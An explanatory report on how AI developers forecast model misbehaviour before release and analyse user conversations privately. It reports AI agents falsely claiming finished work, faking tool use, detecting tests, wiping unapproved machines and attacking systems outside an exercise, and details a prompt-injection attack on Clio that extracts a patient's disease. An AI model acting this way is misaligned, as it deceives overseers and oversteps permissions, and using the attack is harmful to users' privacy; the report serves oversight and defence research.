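Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list and freezes a grader's instructions for each item. The share of replies that each grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecasts. The instructions stay frozen because a change in them could look like a change in the model.

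Williams and colleagues applied this to four models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were mostly forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine covered misaligned behaviour (conduct OpenAI did not intend), such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, and signs that the model thought it was being tested. They used a version of GPT-5 for the grading.

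The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team reconstructed its forecasts for earlier models after the fact. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two errors in the figures it compared its forecasts with, and both corrections made its method look worse.

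### How the forecasts turned out

The first comparison was with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Each prompt is realistic, but the set is not representative of real use. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content in response to 6.7% of the difficult prompts in that category, compared with 0.11% of its replies in real use.

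The difficult prompts could also mislead OpenAI about whether a new model was better or worse. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. Across three releases, the real rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

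That contrast is a little less stark than it looks. Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any of the difficult prompts, so the results gave no direction of change. Without those three cases, the score is nine out of ten against the baseline's seven. Counting the ties as misses is still defensible, because a test on which every model scores perfectly is a poor guide to changes in real use.

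Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of failure type and model release. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way between releases. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the real rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

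The simulation was closer than the simple guess of "no change" for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues stress that it was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a guess of "no change" is bound to do badly on cases chosen because the rate changed, and nobody knows in advance which cases those will be. The simulation was closer in only 3 of the other 9.

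The averages hide some very good and some very bad forecasts. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
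| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best in the first row, where it would have warned OpenAI of a threefold increase that no one could have guessed from the old rate. The largest error is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation and behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, so OpenAI would have expected the behavior almost to disappear when it in fact more than tripled.

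The audit for unknown failures did better with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it found the behavior. The team knows of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, so the audit has succeeded in the only case available, and that failure was fairly common.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of failure rates. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to tell a rare failure from a common one. The largest errors are roughly ten times bigger, and OpenAI has no sure way of knowing before release which forecasts they affect.

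### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not behave like the live service. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running the simulation again after release, with conversations people had actually had with GPT-5.4. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, $r_{\text{new}}$ the rate when it answers conversations from its own traffic, and $R$ the real rate. Then

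$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{R} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{R}$$

The first factor on the right reflects the change in conversations, because both runs use the same model and simulation. The second reflects the simulation, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two can cancel out, so if the old conversations halved the rate and a flaw in the simulation doubled it, the forecast would be correct by accident.

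The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. This is encouraging because engineers can repair software, but they can't control what people ask.

The estimate also depends on which weeks are sampled. For a typical failure, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between successive models. Changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. The team sampled from long periods but now thinks the most recent conversations would have worked better.

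By June 2026 OpenAI was using the method routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) compares simulations of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the current one, GPT-5.5, so that any flaw affecting both simulations equally cancels out. The comparison predicted a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 30% in false claims that work was finished. OpenAI tested each difference at a 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of tests, so about one in ten types of failure whose rates had not changed would appear to have changed.

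When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much that they were not comparable with the new measurements. It says it will prioritise making this check possible in future. It would have to keep the old graders and software running for a few weeks after each release, which seems like little work for learning whether the forecasts are accurate.

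### Whether the model can tell

In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replaying real conversations should remove most of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by giving a separate copy of the model a full transcript and asking whether it came from real use or a test.

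| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% |
| Ordinary tests of ability | 98.89–100.00% | 0.000% |

The detector seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

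When asked whether a transcript is a test, a model nearly always answers correctly (first column), but it seldom mentions the possibility unprompted during an ordinary test of ability (second column). The second column is more relevant to behaviour, though it counts only cases where the model writes that it may be in a test. Simulated chats score much like real ones on both measures, as expected, since everything except the last reply is real.

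### Agents and simulated tools

The method is harder to apply to agents, because their behaviour depends on what their tools return. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read and change files, databases and websites. OpenAI cannot restore all of these to their earlier state, and running an untested model on live systems to see whether it deletes things would be reckless.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issued a command, the simulator generated a plausible result. They gave the simulator a record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a searchable collection of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. Commands that needed only the code could actually be run.

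To test how convincing the simulation was, the team showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra resources, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% figure may be somewhat optimistic. In OpenAI's two later reports, which used newer models as both simulator and judge, the judge picked the simulated ending about 42% of the time.

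The 120,000 sessions in this study came from OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. The best evidence that the approach works comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the simulation predicted would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. When staff began to use the model, OpenAI saw increases similar in size to those predicted. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and wiped working files from them.

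In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a marked improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the grader gave Astra 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models.

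OpenAI replies that the gap remains, at about 57% fewer flags, even when counting only the tasks in which neither model showed such awareness. It also considers the judge's 42.6% a better guide to realism. Neither reply settles the matter. The judge compares two transcripts side by side, which is a different task from noticing something odd during one's own work. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that Astra may recognise tests without writing this down, since it has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does.

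No one has shown that Astra does this, but the objection reveals a weakness in the measurement that follows from the formula for $q$. If a grader catches half as large a share of a new model's failures as it did of the old model's, the number of true flags halves even if the new model fails just as often. OpenAI's graders rely partly on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' did. The company's tests suggest that graders can detect highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning, so a large error is less likely for deletions than for deception. To rule out such an error, OpenAI would need to measure the grader's catch rate separately for each model.

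Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Test awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute could not yet say whether the model would have done the same if it had believed the targets were real.

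### What the samples leave out

The ChatGPT forecasts would not cover the burst-pipe assistant on the insurer's website, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts and API traffic. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A forecast that is accurate for the remaining conversations may be wrong for an insurer whose prompts contain many pages of policy text. OpenAI makes the same reservation about its Codex results, which describe how its own engineers work.

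Some failures also develop over several replies. The simulation replaces only the last reply, so everything before it reflects the old model's behaviour. It could therefore miss a new model's tendency to lead people astray over, say, twenty exchanges. In early experiments the team found no real benefit in simulating several exchanges, which suggests that this limitation matters little for most of the failures on its list. It may matter more for emotional dependence, which probably builds up slowly and was three times as common as forecast, although a flaw in the simulation could equally explain the difference.

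An agent's failure rate per step can make it seem safer than it is. If each step carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious mistake, independently of the others, then a task of 500 steps has about a 5% chance of at least one. A step-by-step count might also miss a plan that an agent spreads over many harmless-looking steps. Grading whole tasks would help with both problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now runs a misalignment monitor on all outside use of Astra that involves tools, so it should at least have the data to do this.

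Rare catastrophes are the hardest to measure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet a service with a billion conversations would produce about a hundred such failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of failure, the study used a stricter standard of at least ten cases among GPT-5.4's roughly 700,000 conversations. Only failures that occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations were almost certain to meet that standard. The study also assumed that the audit would detect every kind of failure with at least ten cases.

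One remedy is to sample more heavily where failures are likely and correct for this in the estimate. Suppose a filter that needs little compute marks 10,000 of a million conversations as risky. The developer grades all of those and a random 1% of the rest, and counts each failure in the second group a hundred times. This gives an unbiased estimate from grading about a fiftieth of the conversations. LASER, a method announced in OpenAI's *Research and Releases*, similarly uses simple classifiers to choose which data a more expensive model should examine. But if the filter misses a kind of failure, the estimate for that kind depends on the thinly sampled group, where each case found adds a hundred to the total.

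A related problem is estimating how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, published in 2025, points out that a trick for getting round a model's safeguards might fail in thousands of tests and then succeed after a million attempts in real use. The paper estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each of a modest number of prompts, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to those expected in a much larger set.

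Another approach, importance sampling, deliberately makes harmful answers more common and then corrects for it. If an altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues apply this to answers too rare to find by asking the model repeatedly. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself. On a small open-weight model, they needed a thirtieth as many samples as plain repetition would take.

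These methods account for the randomness in a model's answers, but not for how many people will send a dangerous prompt. Measuring that requires real traffic, and past traffic predicts it poorly when a new model can do things that people had no reason to ask of the old one.

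## Learning from conversations without people reading them

Measuring failures in real traffic means processing conversations where people describe their illnesses, debts and marriages. Having staff read them is intrusive, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) adds that the work is repetitive, sometimes distressing and far too large for any human team. Developers therefore want to learn about general patterns in conversations without anyone reading individual ones.

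People often confuse three ways of protecting users when developers analyze their conversations. A developer can remove identifiers from each record, publish only totals, or use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the published result. A system can use one of these without the other two.

### Removing names

De-identified data are records with names and other direct identifiers removed. Suppose the insurer deletes every name, address and policy number from its assistant's logs. If one message mentions a pipe that burst above the kiln in a chapel the customer is turning into a pottery school, people from her town could still work out who wrote it.

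Finding such matches used to take time and expertise. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) shows that an AI agent can now find some of them quickly and cheaply. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, with some details redacted. Li had a language model pick out the 24 that mentioned published work from the 125 interviews with scientists, then had an AI agent search the web for the publications. The agent found them for six interviews. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the speaker. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

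Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This may be a fair answer on consent, but Anthropic conceded the technical point. *AgentDoxx* (2026) later ran searches on all 1,250 interviews, which led to a named individual in 61 cases. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tried to identify the scientists behind 33 of the transcripts. None of these studies had a list of the true identities, so they all had to judge how well the details matched. Long interviews about someone's work are also probably easier to trace to a person than a typical chat.

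### Publishing only totals

A developer can instead keep the records private and publish the number of conversations in each group, leaving out groups below a minimum size. Readers can sometimes work out an omitted number by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic does not treat this as a harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. That seems reasonable for frustration, but subtraction would reveal a medical diagnosis in the same way.

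Fake records are a more serious problem. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a percentile to expose one person's record. Alice's record contains either one harmless topic or that topic and an embarrassing one. An attacker adds 82 fake records with one topic and 17 with two. When the 100 records are sorted by number of topics, Alice's is the 83rd, so the 83rd percentile is her number of topics. A minimum group size of 100 would not protect her, because the fake records count towards it.

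Minimum group sizes also hide things the developer wants to know. If the insurer's assistant gives bad answers only in Welsh, and 30 customers a month write in Welsh, a minimum of 50 removes the only group getting bad answers.

### Differential privacy

Let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Let $M$ be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into a published result. In the definition that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use, $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

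$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one record can hardly change the chance of any result. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the limit on this change, and smaller values give stronger protection. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit, and it can be zero for a simple count.

To publish a count, a developer can add random noise. In the version Liu and colleagues use, the chance that the noise equals a whole number $k$ is

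$$\Pr[\text{noise}=k] = \frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\;e^{-\varepsilon |k|}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is zero 46% of the time, plus or minus one 34% of the time, and larger than that 20% of the time.

Suppose three customers in a village asked the insurer about bankruptcy, and a neighbour wonders whether one particular woman was among them. If she was, the insurer has a 46% chance of publishing "3". Without her, the true count would be 2, and the chance of publishing "3" would be 17%. The first probability is $e^1$ (about 2.7) times the second, the largest ratio the definition allows. A neighbour who started out 50% sure she had asked could end up at most 73% sure. This limit holds even if the neighbour knows everyone else's records or planted them, so the attack on Alice fails against a differentially private percentile.

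The same noise distorts small counts far more than large ones. A count of 1,000 might be published as 999 or 1,002, which is a negligible error. A count of 3 is published incorrectly more than half the time and may well appear as 1 or 5. If the true count doubled to 6 the next month, the published figures might show no change.

The parameters also add up across statistics about the same conversations. Ten statistics with $\varepsilon = 1$ each have a total of 10, which gives very little protection, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. A developer that keeps computing new statistics about last month's traffic must therefore add more noise each time, accept a weaker guarantee or stop.

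### Clio

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, uses aggregation and instructions to language models. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy hard to apply to a system that writes detailed descriptions, so they chose several informal protections and tested the result. The system works as follows:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. For the burst pipe, the answer might be "find out whether home insurance covers water damage".
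2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into clusters by assigning each to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.
4. Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, along with some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
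6. A further model, the auditor, rates each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score below 3.

Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. Clio can find uses and problems that nobody thought to look for because, unlike the graders that estimate failure rates, it does not need a definition of the failure in advance.

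To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. People also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% of them accurate. The main error was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several subjects.

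In the privacy test of 5,000 real conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The last result depends on the accuracy of the auditor, which had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The team made the private examples among those test examples by inserting invented personal details into clean descriptions, so the 98% figure is weaker evidence that the auditor can catch facts that identify someone only in combination. The sample of 5,000 conversations also may not have included anyone trying to defeat the system.

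Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers, the automatic filters that flag harmful conversations. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team looked for clusters where the ratings and the filters disagreed. The filters had wrongly flagged people seeking help with their CVs, programmers asking about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, but these agreed well rather than perfectly with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.84), so either the model or the filters could be wrong when they disagree.

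For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off some of the protections. It keeps small clusters, skips the audit, and can trace results back to accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see them. Anthropic used this version of Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, and the pattern became visible only when the conversations were grouped together. Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unexpected misuse before the 2024 US elections and after giving Claude control of a computer desktop in October of that year.

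### Findings that nobody can check

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let three outside research groups run studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude.

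Questions about faults are especially risky, because a model asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, with no option to answer "nothing", will find something in every one. The descriptions then tend to exaggerate. According to Anthropic's appendix, agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". The instructions for writing descriptions contribute to this because they slightly favor clusters that clearly describe harm.

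The size of a cluster is also a poor measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation is put in only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with a classifier that has fixed categories, and reading the clusters to learn what each category contains. The classifier is subject to the same errors as graders, and here people can't read the flagged cases to check them.

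### An attack with 49 fake patients

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could get private facts out of such a system. They attacked a copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's live one. Kairouz also worked on the two Google systems described below, which take a rival approach.

The attacker wants to know which disease a particular person has discussed with Claude, and already knows the person's age, sex and one symptom. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 nearly identical chats about a patient who fits that description. Each chat contains prompt injections, text written so that a model will treat it as instructions. One makes the first model copy the text instead of paraphrasing it, and another instructs the model that writes the cluster's description to include the disease.

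On their own, the 49 fake chats are one short of the minimum, so Clio drops them. If the real patient's chat lands in the same cluster, the total reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description that may include the disease. Because of the minimum size, which is meant to protect the patient, the fake cluster appears only when the patient's chat is in it.

For ethical reasons, Annamalai and colleagues used 100 invented patients as targets. They mixed each patient's chat into 1,000 real chats from WildChat and ran Clio with four families of models. With Claude models, the best version of the attack named the right disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a language model that saw only the age, sex and symptom. With Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, the attack succeeded for 81%.

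A more cautious version of the attack answers only when a published description matches the patient and names a disease. With Claude, it answered for 17 patients and was right every time. With Qwen, it answered for 65 and was right 98% of the time. This is arguably worse than an attack that succeeds more often but makes more errors, because the attacker knows which answers to believe.

In a further test, Clio's auditor examined 163 descriptions from which the attacker had correctly extracted a disease, and it rejected none of them. It gave more than half the top mark for privacy, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and sex are common facts. Another variant of the attack disguised the result as a request to write a paper about covid-19 and the disease in question, which a human reviewer would have little reason to remove.

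The attack gets much harder as the dataset grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack gave an answer for 26% of patients when the dataset had 1,000 chats, 8% when it had 10,000 and 2% when it had 100,000. The answers were still all correct, but the 2% figure represents just two invented people.

Annamalai and colleagues also assume that the patient's chat is in the sample. If a study samples one conversation in every 1,000, the patient's chat has a 0.1% chance of being included, and the attacker has to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 of them into the sample. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so the planted chats would have to come from many different accounts.

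Anthropic responded promptly when the team reported the attack. It questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and it described improvements it was considering, such as better filtering. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic judged planted conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Outsiders learn the dates of a study only afterwards, and their fake conversations would have to get through sampling, clustering and staff review.

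Anthropic also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify anyone in the clusters from its pilot. They identified no one, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit could not have detected their attack, because the testers received finished clusters and could not plant anything beforehand. An outside researcher, or a friend of one, might also know the details of a study in advance.

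Both sides seem to be right about different questions. A typical Claude user faces very little risk from this attack, and nobody has shown it working on the live system. But the user's protection comes mostly from the difficulty of getting into the sample. The instructions to omit private details and the auditor were meant to be independent layers of defence, but they failed together when someone deliberately attacked them. Annamalai and colleagues think similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have the same weakness, but did not test them. OpenAI's should be harder to exploit in one respect, because it sorts conversations into fixed categories instead of writing free descriptions.

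### Google's private insights

Urania, which Google researchers published in June 2025, is roughly Clio with differential privacy. It adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description without seeing any conversation or summary. An instruction planted in a conversation can therefore change, at most, which keywords that conversation contributes.

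This approach loses detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chats, then measured how many of the topics found by the simplified Clio were also found by Urania. Each total below is the sum of the parameters for the separate steps.

| Total $\varepsilon$ | Share of topics found |
|---:|---:|
| No noise | 0.907 |
| 17 | 0.723 |
| 14 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.271 |
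| 5 | 0.078 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The descriptions also became vaguer. For a conversation in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio gave "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Even $\varepsilon = 5$ is a weak guarantee, because one conversation can still change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148.

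A language model acting as judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions in 62 to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored each description separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the lost detail more than the model did.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With $\varepsilon = 25$ and Claude models, the cautious version of the attack was right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. With $\varepsilon = 50$ and Qwen, it was right every time. Both values of $\varepsilon$ are far too high to give a useful privacy guarantee, so the partial protection at 25 came from noise that happened to mislead the attacker.

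Google has since applied the method with a much stronger guarantee. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, without looking at any images or prompts. They report a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04, which would take someone from even odds to about 51%. Applied directly to a count, that value means typical noise of about 25, though sampling at random from a larger pool can allow less. The study sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and dropped those with fewer than 50. The clusters averaged about 2,500 conversations, so noise of 25 would change a typical count by only about 1%. *SHIP* (2026) already compares five methods with strict guarantees of this kind.

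Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so the privacy loss for someone with 100 conversations in the data could be up to 100 times the stated $\varepsilon$. The guarantee also covers only the analysis's output and does not prevent the company's staff from reading the original conversations.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the input data. A processor with this feature encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. The processor can also produce a signed statement identifying exactly which program is running, and other machines can check this statement before sending the program any data.

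In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* announced Google's system for analysing data this way. That October, Cheu and colleagues extended it to text that needs a language model to interpret, and used it to find out what people record with Recorder, a Google app that transcribes speech on the user's phone.

The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it and the privacy parameters they must use. A key service, itself running in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. One program uses a small language model, Gemma, to assign the transcript to a topic, and resets the model after each transcript so that nothing carries over to the next. Another program counts the topics and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy totals.

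Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the key service and the policy appear in a public log. The code is open, so outsiders can verify without Google's cooperation that noise protects every result. Cheu and colleagues deliberately leave the language model's instructions out of the policy, so outsiders can't verify what Google is asking. The noise limits how much the totals reveal about a transcript, whatever the model does with it.

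The guarantee depends on the hardware maker being honest and independent of Google. It also doesn't yet cover side channels, indirect clues such as an encrypted file's length or a program's running time. Capacity is also limited. According to slides from a USENIX conference in June 2026, Google's production version ran a model of 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors and handled on the order of 100,000 inputs in a batch. Larger models need graphics chips with the same protections, which Google was still working to add. A small model will put some transcripts under the wrong topic, and engineers can't read a sample to see how often.

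### Rare failures and small groups

Private analysis suits questions about common events. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* gives examples such as whether a translation model struggles with new slang in one region, or whether people ignore suggested replies because the replies are socially awkward. If thousands of users have the problem, noise and minimum sizes barely affect the answer.

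Many of the failures in OpenAI's forecasts were much rarer. GPT-5.2 encouraged emotional dependence in 12.6 of every 100,000 replies. If conversations failed at the same rate, a sample of 250,000, the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot, would contain about 31 such failures. A minimum of 50 would hide them all. A sample of a million would contain 126, which is above the minimum. A developer that already knows what it is looking for can therefore often make up for what the protection hides by using more data.

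Differential privacy is less of an obstacle here than the ruined count of 3 suggests, because a count that small already has a large sampling error, and the noise from $\varepsilon = 1$ is slightly smaller. Tracking many kinds of failure together is harder. If a conversation can count towards any of 20 kinds and the total $\varepsilon$ must stay at 1, each kind gets $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the typical noise rises to about 20. A count of 31 is then nearly useless, although a count of 3,000 is still usable.

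Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to monitor, because the developer must discover them before it can count them. Clio needs enough similar cases to form a cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Urania can find a failure only if it matches words on its list. The 92% of topics lost at $\varepsilon = 5$ probably included a disproportionate share of small ones, though Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared.

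Better methods won't help a differentially private system detect a single conversation. Suppose a developer wants a differentially private alarm (with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$) that sounds when one user gets usable instructions for a weapon. If it sounds 1% of the time when there is no such conversation, the definition allows it to sound at most 2.7% of the time when there is one. A reliable alarm would reveal that the conversation had taken place, which the guarantee rules out.

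To catch such cases, developers need a second system without that guarantee, as Anthropic has with its safety runs. They also need it to find and fix the causes of faults. From a private count, Anthropic could have learned in 2025 that Thai characters were appearing in English answers, but not why. People whose conversations go through the second system are protected only by rules about which staff may read the text, for what reason, and how long the company keeps it.

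## What developers may collect and keep about individual users

The company that runs a chatbot may keep a user's messages for years, though the user probably gives them no more thought after reading the reply. For example, a man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder might ask whether he can take ibuprofen for his back, and mention in passing that his last blood test showed poor kidney function. Ibuprofen can raise the lithium in his blood to a dangerous level, and weak kidneys add to the risk, so a good answer tells him to ask a doctor or pharmacist first.

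### Four uses of one conversation

An AI company uses a user's message to write the reply. It may also run the message through filters that look for misuse, use it to check whether the reply was correct, and train a later model on it. Each use has its own permission, its own limit on how long the data may be kept, and its own set of people who may read it, though users tend to think of them all as a single use. The differences are clearest in Europe, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for each purpose.

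OpenAI's legal basis for processing a user's data to produce replies is its contract with the user, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). The conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. A deleted conversation disappears from the account at once, but OpenAI's systems may normally hold it for up to 30 more days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Staff have little reason to read a conversation for the purpose of producing replies unless the user asks for help.

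OpenAI uses personal data to detect misuse on the basis of a legal duty where it has one and otherwise on the basis of "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data for good reasons of its own unless the user's interests override them. Users can't switch this monitoring off. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its filters gave them for up to seven. At OpenAI and Google, people may read conversations to check for misuse even if the user has opted out of training.

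Developers also usually rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training on user data, but users can refuse this use. If a user doesn't refuse, the company may keep a copy of the data for years with the user's name removed, and contractors may read it.

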